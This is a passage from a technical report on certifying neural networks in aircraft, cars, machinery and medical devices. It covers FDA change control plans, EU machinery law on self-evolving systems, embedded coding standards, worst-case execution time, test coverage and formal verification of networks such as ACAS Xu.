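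A frozen network grows out of date. When a developer finds that its error rate has risen, the obvious remedy is to retrain it on newer data, but this brings back the risk of regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work.

### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer may sell the changed version. A manufacturer that wanted to improve a network every few months would therefore have to submit a long series of applications. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer instead describes the future changes when it submits the original device, and the FDA reviews both together.

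The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. Manufacturers can include a plan in an application through any of the three main routes to the American market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale, De Novo classification for new, lower-risk types of device, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a further application. Other changes may need one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

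The FDA published a draft of the guidance in April 2023 and a final version on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version dates from 18 August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, so a manufacturer may propose a different approach.

Under a change control plan, the FDA approves a procedure for producing functions rather than a particular function. The later versions and their test results don't exist when it authorises the plan, so patients' protection depends largely on the validation method. If a plan required only that a new version match the old one's average accuracy, the sign detector with 21% errors in snow would pass. Setting a separate limit for each important condition and requiring a case-by-case comparison with the previous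 version would catch it. For medical devices, the conditions would be patient groups and scanner types instead of weather.

### "Self-evolving behaviour" in European machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines such as presses and saws, along with their safety components. Aircraft, trains and ordinary road vehicles come under other laws. Manufacturers of most machinery can assess its conformity themselves, but they must involve a third party for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for machines that have such systems built in. According to *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), slides from the German machinery association VDMA, the manufacturer can have a sample of the product examined, have each unit examined individually,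 or have its whole quality system assessed.

The regulation allows learning in service but requires manufacturers to include in their risk assessment any hazards they can foresee from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour. Control systems must prevent any changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes made during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space and be correctable at any time. To support later investigation, the machine must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload and data on safety-related decisions for one year. These rules limit the effects of learning, much like the bounded weights discussed above, but they do not specify how a manufacturer could show that a network will stay within the limit.

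Updates get less attention. A "substantial modification" to a machine already in use requires a new conformity assessment. A change counts as one only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes it necessary to add either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength. This definition fits retrained networks awkwardly. An update that makes a detector miss more people increases a risk, but the natural remedy is a better network, and it is doubtful whether that counts as one of the listed measures.

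It is also unclear whether frozen networks belong to the special category, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, the testing company Intertek (2025) notes that most machine-learning models have fixed parameters once deployed. It argues, however, that classification under the law depends on a system's capabilities and not only on when it learns, so a model with fixed parameters may still count if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs.

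The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, offer some support to each side. In the text that Parliament adopted in April 2023, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), recital 54 cites the systems' "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" as reasons for third-party assessment. A frozen network is as opaque as one that learns, and it depends as much on its data. But recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network cannot learn in service, though it is debatable whether anyone "programmed" its decisions. Gorenflos López notes that there are many possible gradations between software that can learn and software that cannot.

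The narrower reading seems closer to the wording. If training before release were enough to make behaviour self-evolving, "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches". For a frozen camera system that stops a press when a hand comes near, the broad reading makes third-party assessment compulsory, while the narrow one applies the ordinary rules for devices that detect people, which do not always require it.

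The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation that may settle the question, although it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October 2026 the group writing the Commission's guide had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was adopted on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now be part of the Machinery Regulation instead of applying through the EU's general AI Act. The Commission must add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. The amending text, reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, does not change the category of self-evolving systems,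 so the uncertainty about frozen networks remains.

### How much freezing settles

Freezing a network fully satisfies the requirement of constant behaviour. The error rate can still change, but the requirement never guaranteed a constant error rate, even for conventional software.

But constant behaviour gives less assurance when a component is known to make errors. A change in operating conditions can make the inputs a network gets wrong much more common, so the network can fail more often even though it hasn't changed. Conventional safety-critical software should go into service with very few errors, so there are few for such a change to expose.

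Developers can partly close this gap by stating an error rate for each operating condition and basing the safety argument on the worst one. For the new sign detector, that rate is 21%. The overall rate cannot exceed 21%, whatever the mix of snowy and other images, as long as the rate within each condition stays the same. The old version's worst rate is 1%, so this method also reveals the regression that was hidden in the average.

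The method requires more data, because each condition needs enough test cases of its own. Two errors in 200 snowy images are compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, so they are much weaker evidence for a 1% rate than 100 errors in 10,000. The method also works only for conditions that someone has listed. If the detector fails on wet taxiway signs lit from behind by a low sun, and nobody made that a separate condition, those errors stay hidden in the average until the condition occurs in service.

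## Coding standards and bounded running time

To use a frozen sign detector in an aircraft, developers must turn it into a program for the aircraft's computer. They must write the program to a coding standard and show that it always finishes in time. Neural networks meet the coding standard with little trouble, mainly because its rules do not cover the weights. Whether they meet the timing requirement depends heavily on the hardware.

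### What coding standards forbid

C, the usual language for embedded software, allows many constructions that are hard to check, and a coding standard restricts programmers to a safer part of the language. Car makers commonly use the MISRA C guidelines. A much shorter list is Gerard Holzmann's *The Power of 10*, which *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) cites alongside ISO 26262. Such lists differ in detail, but they share a core:

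- Every loop needs a fixed upper limit. A loop that repeats "until the reading settles" will never end if the sensor is broken.
- Functions may not call themselves, which programmers call recursion. Each call takes up more of a memory area called the stack, and if the calls go deeper than expected, the program can overwrite other data.
- The program may not request memory while it is running. Suppose 50 kilobytes are free, but in five separate pieces of 10. A request for 20 will fail, and whether this ever happens depends on everything the program has done since it started.
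- Programmers must avoid language features with unclear meaning. C does not specify whether the program runs f or g first in the expression f() + g(). If both functions change the same variable, two compilers can produce programs that give different results.

Tests can easily miss such errors, which may appear only after days of operation or a change of compiler. The first three rules also let engineers calculate how much time and memory a program can use.

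### Code that passes, weights that nobody reads

The following C code computes one layer of a network, with 128 inputs and 64 neurons:

```
for (i = 0; i < 64; i++) {
    float sum = b[i];
    for (j = 0; j < 128; j++) {
        sum += w[i][j] * x[j];
    }
    y[i] = (sum > 0.0f) ? sum : 0.0f;
}
```

Both loops have fixed limits, no function calls itself, and the arrays can have fixed sizes. A reviewer could check the code in a few minutes. Many networks consist largely of layers like this one, with different sizes and sometimes a different operation in the middle.

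Everything this layer has learned is in the 8,192 weights in array w and the 64 constants in array b. If both arrays held random numbers, the code would still comply with every rule above, but the network would be useless. A reviewer who knows the requirement can spot a "less than" that should be "greater than" in conventional code, but can't spot a wrong weight in the same way, because humans cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

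Compliance with a coding standard is therefore weaker evidence for a network than for a conventional program of the same length. It still has some value, because code that follows the rules is less likely to crash, hang or overwrite the memory of other functions on the same computer. Bad code could cause any of these failures even if the network's weights were perfect.

The software that usually surrounds networks complies far less easily. In an early audit, Tabani and colleagues (2019) found that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, fell short of several software guidelines in ISO 26262. Part of the difficulty comes from running networks on GPUs. In CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, a program normally requests memory on the GPU and passes pointers (memory addresses) to the code that runs there. ISO 26262 recommends limiting the use of pointers and not creating data objects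 while a program runs. A developer can avoid the conflict by generating plain C for an ordinary processor, as most of the work for aircraft does.

### From the training framework to the aircraft

Developers train networks in frameworks such as PyTorch or Keras, which are large, change often and were never meant for avionics. An exporter then writes the trained network to a file in an exchange format, a code generator turns the file into C, a compiler translates the C into machine instructions, and a processor executes them. Each step can slightly change the function the network computes, and a bug in one of the tools can change it badly.

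ED-324, the draft aviation standard, puts a written description of the model in the middle of this path. The description must unambiguously define every operation and how the operations fit together, so that programmers have a complete specification to start from. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) examines whether ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a widely used exchange format, can serve as this description. An ONNX file lists a network's operations, the connections between them and the weights.

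Some of the operation definitions in the ONNX format lack critical details. ONNX also does not define what should happen when a result is too large for its number format. For example, a signed 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127. If a program adds 1 to 127, one processor may return −128 and another may return 127, and the ONNX file does not specify which is correct.

The team always had to adjust the exported file before a code generator would accept it. One of their two networks used LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which are designed for series of measurements. None of the generators they considered supported these layers, so they rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a modelling tool with its own code generator.

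A working group is writing SONNX, a safety-related profile of ONNX, to give each operation a formal definition. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) call the approach promising but argue that the profile will be useful in practice only with qualified tools. A tool is qualified when its developer has demonstrated that it is reliable enough that engineers need not check every output. They also object that the profile lacks broad adoption and that fixing the algorithm for each operation prevents optimisation for particular hardware, which makes the code slower. Valot also co-wrote the paper that introduces SONNX.

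TVM, a popular optimising compiler for neural networks, applies so many transformations that engineers struggle to trace a machine instruction back to the operation it came from, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025). The paper's replacement works in a few separate steps and saves the result of each, so an engineer can compare each step's input with its output.

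### Exact and approximate copies

Accuracy results from the training framework are valid for the aircraft only if the embedded program computes the same function, or one close enough. The 2025 paper distinguishes four levels of detail at which a description can fix the function, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas, for ideal numbers |
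| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result does not fit |
| SL2 | The order of all additions and multiplications, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential |
| SL3 | How the operations map onto the hardware, including every rounding |

If both programs match at SL3, their outputs agree to the last bit. This is costly to achieve, because developers may have to reconstruct how a particular version of the framework carries out each calculation. The paper therefore also offers an approximate method. Let t be the correct value for some input, x the trained network's output and y the embedded program's output. Then

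|y − t| ≤ |x − t| + |y − x|

If the embedded program's output never differs from the trained network's by more than ε, its mean absolute error can exceed the network's by at most ε. The team's LSTM network, which estimates the weight of a helicopter in flight, had a mean absolute error of 0.053 on the scale of its output. The designers allowed 0.07, which leaves a margin of 0.017 for rounding and approximation. The team repeated this for eight measures of accuracy. The strictest was R², the share of the variation in true weight that the estimates account for. It had to be at least 0.83 and was 0.841, from which the team derived a margin of 0.008.

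On 4,288 test samples, the C code's outputs on an embedded processor never differed from the trained network's by more than 0.0000007, well within the margin. The team also tested less precise number formats on a server. The largest difference was 0.0004 with 16-bit integers, which was acceptable, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits, produced a difference of up to 0.02, which was too large.

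The margin of 0.008 looks too generous. Its formula uses the network's bias, the average error after positive and negative errors cancel. That covers the worst case only if rounding shifts every output by the same amount in the same direction. If rounding can make each error larger in its own direction, the formula must use the mean absolute error instead, and the same figures give a margin of about 0.003. The 32-bit C code passes easily under either margin. A standard 16-bit floating-point version, which differed by up to 0.003, would have almost no room under the smaller one.

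The team measured the largest difference on test samples and acknowledges that it has not yet soundly proved a bound. Even a proven bound would protect averages better than individual decisions, since a tiny difference can still change a label, as it did with the "shirt" and the "coat".

For their 2026 version of the weight estimator, Valot and colleagues chose exact copying, which required the embedded program to reproduce the trained network's output bit for bit. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so crews work with a pessimistic estimate. The network instead estimates the weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. The team assumed that it needs assurance level C. Its mean error on the test data was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3%. Because the outputs had to be identical, the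 team could use this result for the embedded program too.

They compared nine combinations of processor, compiler, compiler settings and number format, and eight reproduced every output on the test data exactly. In the ninth, the compiler had used fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds only once, at the end. For example, suppose a processor calculates 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36 in decimal arithmetic with three significant digits. With separate instructions, it rounds the product, 1.3653, to 1.37 and then subtracts 1.36 to get 0.01. With a fused instruction, it subtracts 1.36 from the unrounded product and gets 0.0053. A stricter compiler setting turned the instruction off, and the outputs then matched.

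The team also redesigned the network to suit the embedded program. Its LSTM layers originally used one function that requires exponentials, which are slow to compute, and another whose output has no upper limit. They replaced both with a clamp, which sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This changes what the network computes, so developers may have to train it further to restore its accuracy.

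The weights are stored in a separate file, as a parameter data item under DO-178C, so the team can retrain the network without changing the code or repeating the code's paperwork. The new network still has to pass its accuracy tests. At power-on, the computer verifies the file's integrity with a checksum. A measure of the weights' overall size must also stay below its value before training. Together with a mathematical analysis of each layer's range, this rule guards against numbers that grow too large for their format. It does not test accuracy, since the random weights from before training would also comply if they were scaled down slightly.

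### Why running time is often easy to bound

A braking system that recognises a sign correctly but half a second late may be useless. Engineers therefore need the worst-case execution time, the longest time a program can take on given hardware. This is difficult to find for many programs because the number of steps depends on the input. A route planner may finish at once on an open airfield but search for a long time when many taxiways are closed.

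A typical image network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input. Take a convolution layer that receives a map of 112 by 112 positions with 64 channels (numbers per position) and produces another map of the same size. To compute each output number, it multiplies a window of 3 by 3 positions, in all 64 input channels, by weights and adds up the products. The number of multiply-adds is

112 × 112 × 64 × (3 × 3 × 64) = 462,422,016

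A neural network typically performs as many arithmetic operations on a black image as on an image of a crowded taxiway. The number varies in some programs, for instance if they skip multiplications by zero, stop early on easy images or process a list of detected objects that can grow. A developer can leave out the first two features and limit the length of the list.

Engineers then have to work out how long the operations take. An analysis tool reads the machine instructions, uses a model of the processor to determine how long each can take, and adds up the times along the slowest path. The fixed loop limits required by the coding rules make this possible. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes an early way to turn a Keras network into C code whose running time engineers can bound on a suitably predictable processor. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues did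 the same with aircraft certification in mind in *ACETONE* (2022). Their generator, also called ACETONE, produces C code for feed-forward networks, in which data pass from one layer to the next without returning. An analysis tool called OTAWA can bound the code's running time.

A valid bound on running time can still be too long. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, analysed a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. On one core, the bound was 29 billion cycles, or 29 seconds at a billion cycles per second. Two convolution layers near the start accounted for 83% of it.

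The researchers then distributed the layers over four cores. The bound for the middle part of the network, which has parallel branches, fell by 46%. The two long-running layers have to run one after the other, so the bound for the whole network fell by only 8%, to 26.8 billion cycles. Developers could lower it further by splitting those layers into smaller pieces, but they would then have to schedule many more tasks. According to the paper, certification costs mean that safety-critical systems rarely use more than four cores at once, so adding more is rarely practical.

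Running time is hardly a problem for a small network. The helicopter weight estimator had to finish within a millisecond. Its loops have fixed limits and the two branches of each clamp take about equally long, so Valot and colleagues found no source of variation in the network's code itself. They timed it on two avionics processors, at 300 and 900 MHz, and concluded that the deadline was not an issue. These measurements don't establish a worst-case bound, so in a full certification project the team would add margins for the behaviour of the hardware.

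### What breaks the bound

Those margins exist because the same instruction does not always take the same time. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory close to the core. Reading a weight from the cache may take a few cycles, while fetching it from main memory can take a hundred or more. Whether the weight is in the cache depends on what the computer did earlier, including work for other programs. If an engineer assumes that every read is slow, the resulting bound might be many times the real running time.

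Cores that share a memory also delay one another. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues ran their network on a four-core chip and saw heavy interference when all the cores read the input at the same time. Another layer normally took about 500,000 cycles, but in one run out of ten it took far longer. A short test campaign could easily miss such a delay. OTAWA has no model of this chip, so they calculated their bound for a simpler processor, and it does not apply to the real one. They also covered interference with a general margin instead of analysing it. The time for the parallel part fell by 31% on the real chip and by 46% in the calculation. The gain for the whole network was 8% in both cases.

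GPUs make the analysis even harder, but large networks need that kind of computing power. Flaherty's trade-press article *Getting to trust AI* reports that current neural-network products for aircraft need 2 to 5 trillion operations per second for each camera. At 30 images per second, the convolution layer above would need about 0.03 trillion operations per second, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations.

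Manufacturers keep secret much of what an engineer would need to know about a GPU. One model comes with 650 kilobytes of microcode, low-level instructions that control functions such as power management, and its manufacturer does not disclose how this code works. A GPU may slow its clock when it gets hot, and recent models may repeat failed operations. Manufacturers also sell chips with faulty regions switched off. Data must travel around those regions, so two chips sold as the same product can take different amounts of time to do the same task. A GPU can also occupy the connection to main memory and delay the main processor, which may be running other critical software.

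GPU software adds to the uncertainty because vendors often supply their fastest libraries only in compiled form, so engineers cannot inspect the loops. The automatic choice of convolution algorithm described earlier can also change the running time between sessions, but developers can turn it off. The secrecy is harder to overcome because, as Flaherty notes, aviation buys too few chips for manufacturers to have much reason to cooperate. One group of developers signed all the necessary agreements for a GPU driver and still could not get the information they needed.

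The article reports an alternative, the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the developer can configure and document. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues worked with the Versatile Tensor Accelerator, an open design for FPGAs that multiplies blocks of numbers quickly. Because the design is public, engineers can examine how every instruction works, and the team's compiler fixes the sequence of instructions in advance. The company Daedalean has used a similar accelerator for its aviation networks.

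In simulation, the accelerator ran LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and produced exactly the expected results. The matrix multiplications took 2,972 cycles, while the team estimates that a modern processor core would need at least 47,552. The whole network took 6,358 cycles, or 9.8 microseconds at 650 MHz.

These figures exclude the time spent loading data from main memory, storing results there, and rearranging the data on the main processor after each of the first two layers. LeNet-5 takes black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, and a network for an aircraft camera would have to move far more data. Because the accelerator shares its main memory with the processor, the excluded time is the hardest part of the running time to bound.

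## Bounded complexity of behaviour: test coverage and formal verification

A program that always finishes in time can still behave in too many ways to check. Its complexity of behaviour is the number of different rules it applies to different inputs. An altitude warning that sounds below 1,000 feet and otherwise stays silent has two rules.

Neither a neural network's running time nor the number of branches in its code indicates this number. The C code for one layer, shown earlier, does the same amount of arithmetic for every input. Apart from its loops, it has a single branch, which passes on a neuron's sum if positive and outputs zero otherwise. But the program reaches that branch once for every neuron and can take either side each time.

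In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a unit is on when it passes on the weighted sum of its inputs and off when it outputs zero. The activation pattern for an input is the list of which units are on and which are off. Among inputs with the same pattern, each of the network's outputs is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which engineers can analyse easily. The number of patterns makes the whole network difficult to analyse, because n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

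### A small network with a huge number of patterns

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that certified avionics might not have enough memory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype that replaced the table with 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs.

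Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these can never occur, because all the units depend on the same five inputs. Each unit in the first layer switches between on and off along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional space of inputs. Fifty such boundaries can divide that space into at most

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

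pieces. The second layer can divide each piece into at most that many again, and so on. Six layers therefore allow at most 2,369,936⁶ patterns, or about 2 × 10³⁸. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 10²¹ years.

### What coverage shows in conventional code

Engineers who test conventional software do not count its behaviours. They measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's structure their tests have exercised. Take a program that should warn the crew if it has detected a sign and either the aircraft is moving fast or the brakes have failed:

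```
warn = 0;
if (sign && (fast || brakes_failed)) warn = 1;
```

Four tests show the difference between three measures of coverage:

| Test | Sign | Fast | Brakes failed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

DO-178C requires statement coverage at Level C, which means that the tests execute every statement. Test 1 is enough for this. Level B requires branch coverage, which means that the tests also take every branch both ways, so test 2 is needed too. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means that the tests show each condition changing the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 show this for the sign, tests 1 and 3 for the speed, and tests 3 and 4 for the brakes.

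If the programmer had forgotten the brakes, the program would still pass tests 1 and 2 but fail test 4. Testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough to find that mistake. Coverage can also expose unintended code. If tests based on the requirements never reach some part of a program, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

A single test can achieve all three kinds of coverage for a network layer. The branch in the layer's code has only one condition, so even Level A requires only that the tests take it both ways. With 64 neurons in the layer, one ordinary image will almost certainly activate some and not others, which takes the branch both ways. The same test covers the loops, because each one repeats many times and then ends. As with the coding rules, a network with random weights would pass too, so full coverage is almost no evidence that the network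 can recognise a sign.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Researchers have looked for coverage measures for the network itself. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. This is easy to measure, but it ignores combinations of neurons. A hundred tests might activate every neuron in an ACAS Xu network at least once but would cover at most a hundred activation patterns.

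Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) adapted modified condition/decision coverage in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. For every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, one of their criteria requires two tests between which the neuron in the earlier layer switches on or off, no other neuron in that layer switches, and the neuron in the later layer switches too. An ACAS Xu network has 5 × 50 × 50 = 12,500 such pairs between its hidden layers, a demanding but manageable number. However, the comparison with ordinary code is loose. A condition such as "brakes failed" comes from a requirement, so an engineer knows what its effect should be, but individual neurons have no such requirements.

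High neuron coverage does not seem to make tests better at finding errors. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues made higher neuron coverage an additional goal of programs that search for misleading inputs. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a bias towards particular output classes. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with a larger model and sharper images. They confirmed that searches guided by coverage are less effective at finding defects than searches that follow the network's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest.

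Coverage measures based on whole layers may do better. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) measured how the outputs of each layer are distributed and found that this measure rose with the diversity of the tests. It could help developers choose more varied test images, but it does not give them a justified point at which to stop testing, as coverage does for ordinary code.

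### Proving a property by hand

Formal verification avoids choosing tests by considering every input in a region at once. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a property as a precondition on the input and a postcondition that the output must satisfy whenever the precondition holds. A small example shows how a proof works. Let x be an aircraft's distance in metres to the right of a taxiway's centre line, with negative numbers to the left. A network with two ReLUs calculates how far off the line it is:

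h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

A warning sounds when y exceeds 1.5. The designers want no false alarms within a metre of the line, so the property is that y is at most 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1.

One way to prove this is to split the problem by activation pattern:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x above 0, up to 1 | y = x, so at most 1 |
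| off | on | x from −1 to just below 0 | y = −x, so at most 1 |
| off | off | x = 0 | y = 0 |
| on | on | none | none |

The property holds in every case, so it holds for the infinitely many inputs in the range. A verification program does the same for larger networks. It writes each layer as a set of equations and inequalities, adds the precondition and the negation of the postcondition, and searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. If the designers had required no alarm for inputs from −1 to 2, the program might have returned x = 1.8, which sets off the alarm.

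Splitting takes too long when there are many units, so verifiers also calculate bounds. The simplest method tracks the range of each number separately. Each of the two units can output anything from 0 to 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because the method does not account for the fact that the units can never both output 1.

Straight-line bounds keep track of this connection. Between −1 and 1, the first unit's output never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and the second's never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives

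y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

Bounds alone can prove a property without splitting. In a deep network, however, they loosen with every layer and may prove nothing. The verifier can then split on one unit, which tightens the bounds in each half, and try again. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's terms, bounds alone are sound but incomplete, meaning that whatever they prove is true, but they may fail to prove a true property.

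### From days to two minutes

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, was an early breakthrough. It let units break the on-or-off rule temporarily, repaired violations one at a time, and split a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems about ACAS Xu networks, while two general-purpose solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none within four hours.

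Harder properties took much longer. One requires that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, after 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days of computing, but timed out on the other four. Finding a counterexample to a rule about which advisories may follow "weak left" took 11 hours on a single network.

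The researchers also proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. For problems in this class, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The reason is that networks can represent logic puzzles. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not a" is 1 − a, and "a or b" is

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

which a ReLU can compute. A network can combine many such statements into one long formula, with extra units to rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. Asking whether the network can ever produce a certain output then means asking whether the formula can ever be true, which is a famously hard problem.

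This result concerns the worst case, and practical networks are often easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) provides the latest evidence. The organisers ran 13 programs on the same problems, with a time limit for each problem. Three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

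The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on a GPU. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the competition. A problem counts as solved if the program proves or refutes the property. The table shows its results for four very different sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Scores and advisories are right in stated encounters | 186 of 186 |
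| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimates stay in an expected range or move the right way as sensor readings change | 62 of 62 |
| Power-grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted settings break physical or operating limits by no more than a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image leave its label unchanged | 160 of 200 |

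The figure for CIFAR-100 understates what verifiers can do with ordinary images, because that set excludes the easy ones. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since a small network with a large region of inputs can be harder to verify than a large network with a tiny region. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but in some of its problems only a single pixel changes.

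Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that labels 83.5% of small colour photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier can also prove that the label stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. When a network of the same design is trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, a verifier can prove this stronger guarantee for 35.5% of the photographs, but the network labels only 57.2% correctly, which is too few for a safety-critical function such as braking.

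### Properties that nobody can write down

Formal verification requires a property that is stated mathematically. Engineers can write one for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but they can still get it wrong. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-rated advisory when the other aircraft was distant and slow. They found that it could in 35 of the networks, but later accepted this behaviour. The property was too strict because the system is strongly biased towards repeating its previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, the system may advise another turn even when the danger is far away.

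For the sign detector, the obvious property to prove would be that the score is above 0.5 whenever the image contains a No Entry sign, but no formula defines the set of images that contain one. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give traffic-sign recognition as an example of a problem that is hard to specify. Developers therefore usually prove local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same label to every image sufficiently close to one that a person has labelled.

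Such a proof covers far more inputs than testing could. In one set of problems in the competition, each colour value in a 32-by-32-pixel picture may change by up to one step on a scale of 0 to 255. A proof then covers up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 1,466 digits, but these are only about one in 10⁵⁹³² of all possible pictures of that size. The proof normally does not cover a picture of the same sign taken from a metre further away.

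Another approach is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. In one set of verification problems, a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images is joined to a second network that generates the images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. An engineer can state a range for each number. Several verifiers solved all 60 problems in the set. The proofs hold for every image that the generator can produce within those ranges, but they do not cover a wet taxiway at night if the generator never produces one.

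### The aircraft is missing from the proof

A proof about a network on its own can show that it gives a certain advisory in a certain situation, but not that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how the aircraft moves and what the network advises next. Engineers usually use simulations to test whether the aircraft avoids collisions. Developers of ACAS Xu tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider too few to prove that the networks have no faults between the tested points.

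*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from an ordinary mathematical model of the vehicle. Suppose a car is approaching the car in front at v metres per second and can reduce that speed by B metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2B) metres to avoid a crash, which is 10 metres if v is 10 and B is 5. Engineers can use such calculations to define an envelope, the set of actions a controller may take in each situation. They then prove that any controller that stays inside the envelope avoids a crash, however long the journey lasts.

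The only thing left to prove about the network is that it stays inside the envelope. This is a property of its inputs and outputs, but it includes a v² term, and standard verifiers handle only weighted sums. The researchers' method, Mosaic, replaces each curve with straight-line approximations, divides the problem into pieces and passes them to a standard verifier. It then checks any apparent counterexample against the original curve.

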